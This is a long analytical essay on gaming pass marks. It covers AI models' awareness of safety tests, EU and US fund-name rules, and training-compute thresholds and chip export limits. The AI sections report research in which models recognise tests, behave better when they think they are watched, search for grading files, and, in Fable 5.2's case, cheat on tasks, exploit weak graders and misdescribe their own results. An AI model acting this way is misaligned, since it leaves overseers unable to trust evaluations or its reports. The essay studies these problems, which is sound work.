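Leaving out a result can also be honest. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a group of tests that put the model in extreme situations to see whether it would do serious harm. According to the explanation Willison quotes, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. Publishing a good score would have been more misleading than publishing none, but readers could distinguish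 this omission from cherry-picking only because Anthropic gave the reason.

### What system cards report about test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers first noticed it in models' written reasoning, where a model might remark that a situation looked artificial. Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave rates of 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models, according to a summary of his talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Some models searched for the files containing the grading instructions.

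A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Counting suspicious remarks therefore gives at best a minimum for how often models notice tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones, and that its internal states appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour so far, but wanted to watch the trend closely.

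Anthropic reviewed transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice the tested model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

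Anthropic's own investigations, cheema adds, found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models, and the company acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in their safety. When a model suspects it is being tested, a good result cannot show whether the model would behave the same way in ordinary use, when it suspects nothing.

A hypothetical chatbot shows how large the error could be. It breaks the rules on 0.05% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 0.4% of the rest. It classifies 90% of test prompts and 5% of real ones as tests. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or 0.085%, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). In real use its rate is 0.05 × 0.05% + 0.95 × 0.4%, or 0.38%, nearly four times the limit. A larger sample is the best remedy for lucky retests, but it makes this problem worse. The chatbot has a 79%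 chance of passing a test that allows 1 violation in 1,000 prompts and a 95% chance of passing one that allows 100 in 100,000.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Mythos 5.2, because the rates are missing. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, not even whether it makes the behaviour better or worse, and that unclear wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common awareness is. The 43% is a frequency, and correcting a safety score for test awareness also requires the size of the effect. Accusing Anthropic of concealment would be unfair, since it published the uncomfortable trend itself.

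Test awareness was METR's main concern about Anthropic's evidence that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was not hiding harmful goals. Other developers have the same problem. Apollo Research found its highest rates of stated test awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark, which mentioned Apollo and METR by name in its reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

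### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can measure the effect of test awareness by changing what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* located the internal signals that accompany test awareness in several open reasoning models, then strengthened or weakened them. Test awareness had a significant effect on safety behaviour, but the effect differed from model to model. Hobbhahn reported a clearer direction for the models that Apollo examined, which did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness and less when researchers increased it. Ordinary tests therefore made those models look safer than they were.

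A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting, illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs added a line at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well.

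The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one artificial task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The improvement was mostly confined to tasks that looked like traps, so those averages alone would give the misleading impression that Anthropic had made its model much more honest. In some runs Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in its own code, so the cheating at first looked like a grader's mistake. It also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming test. peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

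In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) told agents that they were being evaluated and found no significant change in how often the agents acted safely. When they also told the agents what the test was for, the agents acted safely much more often if the stated purpose was correct and much less often if it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour and so revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The models also differ, which could fully explain the different results.

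### Comparing tests with real use

Neither method shows how a model behaves in actual use. Parise and Rubin worked from funds' daily returns. The equivalent for AI is the record of what models do for customers, which developers hold.

Hsu and Arnesen used OpenAI's records to compare six models in safety tests and in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in comparable real decisions, the opposite of what window-dressed portfolios would suggest. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks it is being graded on finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

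That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The link between wrong guesses and the gap is a correlation across only six models. Safety tests also tend to concentrate on difficult cases, and the real decisions may have been easier even though the researchers tried to match the two. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that test awareness always improves a score. A pass mark based on such a test would reject some systems that behave acceptably in use. A developer might respond by training its models to guess the test's purpose correctly, which would raise the score without changing anything for customers.

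OpenAI has also tried to make tests look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with recent conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. According to OpenAI, researchers delete the older model's last answer, have the new model write its own, and count how often the new answers are bad. After the release, they count again in real conversations to check the forecast. In a study of GPT-5.4, when the real rate of a kind of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts usually got the direction of the change right. Because the conversations are real, the model has less reason to suspect a test, and it did so about as often as in actual use.

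This is the closest match to the fund studies because it compares a measured figure with what later happened. It is stronger than those studies in one respect, because OpenAI can observe the behaviour directly. It can still miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Outside testers generally lack recent customer conversations. To see whether public conversations could replace them, OpenAI had five of its models write new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in real use. OpenAI warns that people's use of AI has shifted in recent years, so older conversations may not bring out the same failures.

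### Evidence of intent

None of these studies shows that a developer set out to make a model behave well only in tests. Hsu and Arnesen's result is evidence against this, because a developer that wanted flattering scores would be unlikely to build models that do worse when tested. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The problem can also arise by accident. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to behave well in artificial situations, the model may learn to recognise them, and its scores will improve without anyone having intended to deceive.

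Selective reporting is more deliberate, since a company has to choose which of its 27 variants to release. But the leaderboard's policy allowed it, and companies ordinarily compare variants when developing a product. The leaderboard data don't show whether the companies meant to mislead anyone.

The closest the fund research comes to evidence of intent is its finding that the pattern began only after Morningstar's globe ratings gave managers a reason to care. A similar study of AI would check whether the gap between tests and real use widens once a label or permission to release a model depends on the score. It would need data on real use from before the rule took effect, which so far only the developers have.

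## The 80% rule for fund names

Outsiders can compare funds before and after a naming rule took effect, but they cannot yet make the same comparison for AI tests. ESMA's guidelines on sustainability words in fund names applied to existing funds from 21 May 2025, and data firms have monthly portfolios from before and after that date. Researchers can therefore see what managers did when they had to choose between keeping a word in a fund's name and keeping some of its holdings.

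### How "ESG" spread through fund names

In 2019, about 5% of UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for the general public, had an ESG-related word in their names. By mid-2024 the share was 15%, according to ESMA. Some of the rise came from new funds, but managers also added such a word to the names of 1,834 existing EU funds between 2018 and 2024, by ESMA's count.

As more managers added sustainability terms to fund names, the range of terms narrowed. Before 2015, more than half of the words they added came from a list of about 30 less common terms, such as "earth", "solidarity" and "ecology". After 2021, "ESG" alone made up about 40% of additions. Managers attract more money with a word that investors already know.

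ESMA estimates that adding ESG words to a fund's name increases inflows by 9% of the fund's size in the first year, or 16% if the words are environmental. For a fund of 500 million euros, that is 45 or 80 million euros. At a yearly fee of 1%, the manager earns another 450,000 to 800,000 euros a year for as long as the money stays, while changing the name costs little more than revising some documents.

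The evidence is mixed on whether managers changed their portfolios to match their funds' new names. In 2023 ESMA concluded from earlier research that managers did not always adjust a portfolio after renaming the fund. Gibbon and colleagues, whom ESMA also cites, found that managers were increasingly improving their funds' ESG performance and cutting their exposure to controversial companies after a name change.

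The fashion for adding ESG words to fund names had peaked before the guidelines arrived. Among UCITS, growth in such names slowed abruptly in mid-2021, and from mid-2022 a small but growing number of managers removed the words. Managers who dropped "ESG" from a fund name in 2025 therefore probably gave up less than the 9% in inflows estimated for earlier additions.

### What each word requires

ESMA published the guidelines in May 2024. They are not legislation, but supervisors and fund managers must make every effort to follow them. Every fund with an ESG-related word in its name has to meet the 80% threshold and exclude companies that are involved in controversial weapons or tobacco or that violate UN or OECD standards of conduct. The remaining conditions depend on the word. The table also gives the number of funds in each group in early 2024, taken from ESMA's January 2026 webinar.

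| Words in the name | Funds | Fossil fuel exclusions | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, governance or "transition" words | 425 | No | "Transition" funds need a clear and measurable path |
| Environmental words (including "ESG") or "impact" | 2,472 | Yes | "Impact" funds need a positive, measurable impact |
| Words built on "sustainable" | 1,062 | Yes | At least 50% in sustainable investments |

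The fossil fuel exclusions come from the EU's rules for Paris-aligned benchmarks, a type of climate index. A fund may not hold a company that earns at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas, or 50% from generating electricity that emits more than 100 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Each limit applies separately, so a company that earns 0.9% of its revenue from coal, 9% from oil and 49% from gas would pass all four tests, even though it earns almost 59% of its revenue from fossil fuels.

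These limits still constrain managers more than the percentages do, because managers largely decide what counts towards the 80% and the 50% but have much less room to redefine the share of a company's revenue that comes from coal. They have some room because ESMA publishes no list of companies that exceed its limits, so managers draw up their own lists or buy them from data firms. The exclusions were among the provisions that the fund industry resisted most.

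### What managers did with 924 funds

To see how managers reacted, ESMA searched the websites of the 25 largest EU fund managers by hand for shareholder notices issued between the publication of the guidelines and the deadline a year later. It kept only notices that referred to the guidelines. These notices are the source of the 600 name changes and 530 policy changes mentioned earlier, among 924 funds with 840 billion euros in assets.

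ESMA's webinar gives the shares as 65% and 57%. Its full report of December 2025 gives 64% and 56%, which Agence Europe's *Guidelines on fund names have helped reduce greenwashing, ESMA concludes in report* repeated. ESMA may have rounded the counts, which would explain the difference. The webinar's percentages are better to quote because they match the published counts of 600 and 530 out of 924. The shares add up to more than 100% because managers changed both the name and the policy of about 200 funds.

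The 65% comes from a sample made up mostly of funds that needed some change, not from all ESG-named funds, because a manager whose fund already complied had no reason to send a notice. Morningstar estimated, in a figure ESMA quotes, that about 1,450 funds had been renamed since January 2024, or 30% of those within the guidelines' scope. InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* (2025) found a similar fall of more than 25% in the use of "ESG" and "Sustainability" in fund names.

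Of the renamed funds in ESMA's sample, 61% dropped every ESG word and another 21% moved to a word with easier conditions. Managers removed "sustainable" from two thirds of the funds that had used it. Of these funds, 106 dropped ESG words altogether and 104 replaced "sustainable" with "ESG". That swap frees a fund from the 50% requirement for sustainable investments but not from the fossil fuel exclusions, so it doesn't help a manager who wants to keep an oil company.

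Almost half of the funds that dropped every ESG word replaced them with "Scored", "Screened", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed". Finanzwende, a German campaign group, reported in May 2025 that 674 funds were getting round the climate criteria by changing their names. The evidence for evasion is mixed. Most of the funds using the new words are index funds, which often changed their names because the index provider had renamed the index. "Screened" may also be a fair description of a fund that excludes weapons makers but keeps oil producers.

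The guidelines may still cover some of the new words. ESMA's environmental group includes any word that gives investors an impression of promoting environmental characteristics. A supervisor could argue that "Committed" gives that impression, though "Select" hardly does. ESMA accepts that the new words could be a problem if managers intend them to signal ESG features, and plans to monitor them. Its study of inflows covered only the old words, so it doesn't show whether "Screened" attracts money as "ESG" did.

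Most of the policy changes concerned exclusions. Managers added exclusions to the policies of 475 funds and adjusted minimum percentages for 179, usually by explicitly mentioning the 80% threshold. The documents alone cannot show how much the portfolios changed.

### 17 billion euros became 6 billion

ESMA examined the holdings of 4,017 funds in the second quarter of 2025 and used lists compiled by Urgewald, a German environmental group, to identify companies over the fossil fuel limits. More than half of the funds held none of these companies. ESMA then sorted the holdings by the funds' old names and again by their new ones. The amounts are in billions of euros.

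| Words in the fund's name | Sorted by old names | Sorted by new names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words built on "sustainable" | 2.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Environmental words or "impact" | 15.0 | 4.7 | −10.3 |
| Social, governance or "transition" words | 1.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| No ESG word | 0.2 | 11.1 | +10.9 |
| All funds | 18.7 | 18.6 | −0.1 |

Funds with "sustainable" or environmental words in their names held 17.4 billion euros in excluded companies under the old names and 5.9 billion under the new ones, a fall of two thirds that required no fund to sell any shares. The total for all the funds stayed the same apart from 0.1 billion, which is probably rounding. Of the 11.5 billion that left these two groups, about 10.9 billion was in funds whose new names had no ESG word, and the rest was in funds with social, governance or "transition" words, which have no fossil fuel exclusions.

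New investors still gained, because a fund called "green" is now much less likely to hold an oil producer. ESMA wrote the guidelines to stop misleading names, not to make managers sell holdings.

The 5.9 billion left in funds with the stricter words does not prove that their managers broke the rules. A manager whose own list differs from Urgewald's may hold a company in good faith, and some managers were still selling when ESMA took its snapshot.

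An AI safety label could produce the same kind of improvement. Suppose ten chatbots carry a label and the developers of the three worst drop it to avoid a new pass mark. The average rate of harmful answers among labelled chatbots falls, although no chatbot's answers have changed. A regulator would see this only by tracking the three chatbots that gave up the label as well as the seven that kept it, as ESMA did with funds.

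### The funds that kept their words

Funds that kept ESG words in their names did most of the selling. ESMA found that between April 2024 and May 2025, these funds cut their holdings in excluded fossil fuel companies by more than 40%, or about 5 billion euros. This lowered the holdings from roughly 2.5% of the funds' assets to 1.5%. Funds that removed their ESG words cut these holdings by only about 500 million euros, or 0.2% of their assets, much like Article 6 funds, which make no sustainability claim.

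Among funds with the stricter words, excluded holdings fell by 5 billion through selling and 11.5 billion through renaming. By this rough comparison, selling accounts for somewhat less than a third of the fall.

Even the 5 billion probably overstates what the guidelines achieved. Investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept the regulated words in their names, and a manager who has to pay them out sells some of each holding. If investors withdraw 20 of a fund's 100 euros and the manager sells a fifth of each holding, the fund's investment in excluded companies falls from 2.50 euros to 2.00. That is a 20% cut, but those companies still make up 2.5% of the fund, so it is no greener. ESMA acknowledges that outflows explain part of the difference but has left it to later research to estimate how much.

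The selling also began before ESMA published the final guidelines. Managers might have sold even without the guidelines, or they might have been preparing for them, since ESMA had consulted on the rules in 2022 and issued a public statement about them in December 2023. ESMA also grouped funds by what their managers eventually chose instead of comparing similar funds, which creates a problem similar to the one in Abouarab and colleagues' study of Article 9. Managers with little to sell were the most likely to keep the word, so the 40% does not show what the others would have done if they could not have changed their funds' names.

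Still, the campaigners and the regulator agree on the direction of the guidelines' effect. Urgewald's *Greenwashing in ESG Funds* (2026) reports that a joint study with Finanzwende found the guidelines had led to more transparency and fewer fossil fuel investments in funds with ESG words in their names. The study also criticises many fund companies for strategically renaming funds so they could stay heavily invested in coal, oil and gas. Both findings fit ESMA's figures, but the two sources are not fully independent because ESMA relied on Urgewald's company lists.

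### Which managers gave up the word

ESMA expected managers to rename a fund when keeping the word would force them to sell a lot. To test this, it used a logistic regression, a model that converts a fund's characteristics into a probability:

chance of a name change = e^z / (1 + e^z)

Here z is the sum of terms for the fund's excluded holdings, size, age, past return, type and whether it tracks an index. Each additional percentage point of the portfolio in excluded companies raised the chance of a name change by about 1.8 percentage points. A fund with 6% in such companies was about 9 percentage points more likely to change its name than an otherwise similar fund with 1%.

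The portfolio data come from the second quarter of 2025, when managers who had decided to keep the word in their funds' names had already been selling fossil fuel holdings. Low holdings could therefore be a result of that decision as well as a cause. ESMA reports that the results hold with portfolios from other dates, which removes much of this doubt.

Managers based in the US were also more likely to rename a fund than others with comparable fossil fuel exposure. ESMA said in the webinar that they were about twice as likely, while the difference in the full study is about 65%. Both figures may come from the same logistic regression, because it estimates odds, and the resulting change in probability depends on the starting chance. Its published coefficients imply that, for a fund with excluded holdings, having a US manager multiplies the odds of a name change by about 2.5. That would raise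 a 35% chance to 57%, or about 65% more, and would double a 17% chance.

When a fund held no excluded companies, US managers behaved much more like other managers, with only about 1.3 times higher odds of dropping a sustainability-related word from its name. ESMA suggests that growing hostility to ESG investing in the United States influenced US managers' decisions. If politics alone had driven them, they would presumably have dropped the words from compliant funds as well. Political pressure was more plausibly decisive when managers would have had to sell holdings to keep a word.

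A few large firms could be responsible for much of the US effect, since the models that estimate it cannot also adjust for each manager. ESMA's results hold when the largest firm is left out. Index funds were also more likely to change names in every version of the model, which makes sense because their managers can't sell shares in an oil company that remains in the index they copy.

The regression supports the idea that makers tend to improve products that are close to a pass mark and give up the label on those far from it. ESMA's fossil fuel limits determined which funds fell into each group, and a stricter limit would probably have led to more renaming as well as more selling.

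### The US Names Rule

The United States has had an 80% rule for fund names for much longer. The SEC adopted the Names Rule in 2001 for names that suggest a type of investment, an industry or a region, so a fund with "Japan" in its name needs a policy of investing at least 80% of its assets in investments tied to Japan. In September 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest investments with "particular characteristics", which brought in ESG and sustainability words (Edwards, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Initiates Review of ESG Fund Names Rule*). The extension also covers "growth" and "value".

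The US 80% rule has no counterpart to ESMA's exclusions. A US fund with "sustainable" in its name can put up to 20% of its assets in coal companies and still meet the threshold, while an EU fund with that name may not hold any. ESMA's evidence suggests it was the exclusions that made managers sell shares or drop sustainability terms from their funds' names.

The SEC first gave fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets until 11 December 2025 to comply, and smaller groups until 11 June 2026. In March 2025 it moved both dates back six months, saying this balanced the benefit to investors against the time funds needed to prepare (SEC, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *SEC Defers Names Rule Compliance Date, Permits Rolling Compliance for Existing Funds* (2025) notes that the decision came after the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and Commissioner Jaime Lizárraga had left.

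In a second postponement, in February 2026, the SEC delayed only the N-PORT entries that it has proposed dropping, in which funds would report on their 80% and define the words in their names. The new dates are November 2027 for fund groups with at least $10 billion in assets and May 2028 for the rest. According to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the reporting would cost each fund about $6,185 a year, which is a small sum for most funds. Without these entries, it will be harder for outsiders to check whether a fund has reached its 80% by defining a word broadly.

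The SEC is also reconsidering the 2023 extension itself. Its chair, Paul Atkins, told a congressional committee on 11 February 2026 that the agency intended to review it to reduce unnecessary reporting. A week later, SEC staff published answers to four questions about the rule. Anderson, Allensworth and colleagues (2026) welcomed the answers in *Where We Stand in Early 2026* as likely to reduce the burden on managers.

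Under one of the answers, a fund that has promised money to private investment vehicles may count the cash it is holding for them towards the threshold, provided that the planned investments would qualify, that it reasonably expects to have to pay the money in and that it discloses the approach. A fund with 60% of its assets in qualifying investments and 25% in such cash would pass at 85%. This is reasonable for a fund that is still investing its money, but it also shows that staff guidance can move a fund across a threshold without changing the fund or the number in the rule.

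Other answers interpret words in fund names. A "growth income" fund needs no 80% policy for growth, because "income" makes clear that growth is not the main focus, and "merger arbitrage" describes a technique, not a kind of investment. Rules based on names need continuing interpretation, and ESMA's supervisors will face similar questions about "Committed" and "Screened".

By early December 2026 the 2023 extension was still law. The compliance date for larger fund groups passed on 11 June, and the date for smaller groups is 11 December. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026), which covers the SEC's plans as of July, mentions the proposed cuts to Form N-PORT but no proposal to change the Names Rule, and notes that existing rules apply until the SEC amends them. Many existing funds have later deadlines, which depend on their fiscal years. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Extends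 Compliance Dates for Names Rule Amendments*, a large group's fund with a fiscal year ending in December has until its prospectus update on 1 May 2027. It is therefore too early to measure whether US managers will change their holdings or their funds' names.

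## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Fund managers could leave the scope of ESMA's guidelines by removing a word from a fund's name. A training-compute threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model, so an AI developer can stay below it only by using less compute or counting less of it.

### Two numbers in three laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold, as the July text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows.

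*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer may contest the presumed classification. For example, the developer might argue that a wasteful training run had produced an ordinary model. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute than the threshold, based on criteria that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*).

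California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A model trained with that amount or less is not a "frontier model", and no official can designate it as one. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also bases developers' duties on their size. Any developer that has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a short report with each release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a developer cannot avoid these extra duties by splitting itself up.

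New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026, the governor signed the amendments that aligned it with California's law. Before the amendments, New York had also used compute to identify large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

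| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Legal effect | Presumption | Definition | Definition |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Same as California |
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already copied the definitions, which is early evidence for this. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Any weakness in California's compute threshold may therefore spread. All the state laws could still be invalidated, since DWT expects federal agencies to consider challenging them under a presidential order against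 state AI regulation.

### 28 days or 30

Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is:

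10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

This model falls under the EU's presumption. If the developer stopped training after 28 days, the total would be 0.97 × 10^25 operations and the presumption would not apply. Training crosses the threshold about 22 hours into the 29th day. Customers would be unlikely to notice any difference between the two models.

The estimate of utilisation can matter as much as the extra two days. At 38%, the 30-day run comes to 0.98 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold, while at 42% the 28-day run comes to 1.02 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, so an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 could represent a true total anywhere from about 0.73 to 1.35 × 10^25, a much wider margin of error than a fund manager has in counting euros.

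This imprecision matters only for models near a threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU threshold on any reasonable estimate of utilisation.

### What counts as training

A developer can also change the total by deciding which computing to count. Many developers train a new model partly on synthetic data, which is text written by an older model. Suppose the same 10,000 chips spend one day producing such text before the 28-day run. Counting that day brings the total to 1.002 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, include synthetic data generation in the total, along with the main training run and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

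SB 53 counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from graded results) and "other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data. With 100,000 chips, the same schedule uses 0.97 × 10^26 operations without the extra day of generating training text and 1.002 × 10^26 with it. A developer in California could therefore argue that generating the text was not training, so its model falls below the 10^26 threshold and is not a frontier model.

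Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, makes a bigger difference. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a large model and 2 × 10^24 on a small one that learns from it. The small model's own training is a fifth of the EU threshold, but the combined training is 2.2 times the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Commission's guidelines include the original model's compute, so a smaller version does not lose its status as a general-purpose model just because it took little additional compute to train.

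SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. The first text of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had a separate clause for models made by distillation and otherwise covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The Senate's amended text contains neither the clause nor the cost threshold.

Distillation is even harder to count toward a compute threshold when the large model belongs to someone else. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants stricter export rules, so its account is not neutral. But the legal difficulty is real, because a company that copies a rival's abilities this way uses little compute and may not know how much the rival used.

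Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to modify it would fall below that cutoff, although training a new model with the same amount would trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

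California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who makes small changes to another company's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the law, however dangerous the result.

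### Chips that fell just below a limit

The clearest AI-related case of a product designed to stay below a legal number is in hardware. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

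About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit, so nobody has to infer its purpose from indirect evidence, as Parise and Rubin did for funds. Nvidia complied with the rule by reducing the one specification that put its chips under it, while keeping the performance customers wanted.

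On 17 October 2023, 375 days after the first rule, the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also restricted less powerful chips with a high score for their size, so that companies could not sell several small chips in place of a large one. It added a lower tier of restrictions that began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip.

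| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (GB per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Above | Above |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below | Below |

Nvidia slowed its chips' data exchange when the first rule limited it. When the second rule limited only performance, Nvidia set the H20's performance 32 points below the lower tier and restored data exchange to the H100's full speed. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model, and neither rule limited memory speed. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, a year and a half after the second rule, and relaxed that requirement within months.

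The redesigned chips were good enough to train strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, excluding earlier experiments. At the 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation assumed above, that is roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

### Evidence on models themselves

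There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law. But developers rarely publish their compute, so this is only weak evidence that none has. If they did publish it, researchers could check whether models bunch just below a threshold, with many at 0.9 × 10^26 operations and few at 1.1 × 10^26.

AI developers also have less incentive than Nvidia had to stay below a threshold. Nvidia could sell a chip below the export limits in one of the world's largest markets. Keeping a model below 10^26 operations saves its developer some reporting and the risk of a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a large company that already publishes a safety framework, this is a poor reason to build a weaker model. A mid-sized developer close to the EU threshold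 has more to gain, because the duties would be new to it and it would lose very little by stopping training two days early.

### Frontier models below the number

A threshold can also fail when nobody tries to avoid it, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. This seems to have happened to California's threshold of 10^26 operations within its first year. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

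backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's remark that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. Models far below the line are not what one would expect from a developer trying to stop just short of it. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the legal number, which would make little sense if it were hiding beneath it.

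The disclosure does not identify the models that exceeded 10^26. A commenter who replied to backslashN guessed that Mythos and Fable did, and that several of the Opus models did not. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the duty to publish a report with each release covers only some of its models. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers risk from "frontier models", so a false statement about an Opus model below the threshold might not violate it. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models regardless, so the gap would matter more at a less open company.

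The EU's lower threshold has probably held up better over time. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is at six times the EU threshold, so the presumption covers it, but it falls outside California's definition.

The speed of the change depends on how fast methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, if a model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train this year, an equally capable and equally dangerous one would take 5 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below the EU's.

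Growing compute budgets have the opposite effect. A developer that trains with 2 × 10^24 operations today and triples its compute every year passes the EU threshold in two years, while a leader that started at 2 × 10^26 reaches 1.8 × 10^27. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more models of a given ability and covers more developers that are not leaders. SB 53's drafters wanted to cover the leaders and spare the smaller companies behind them. They acknowledged in the text that those companies' models might also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

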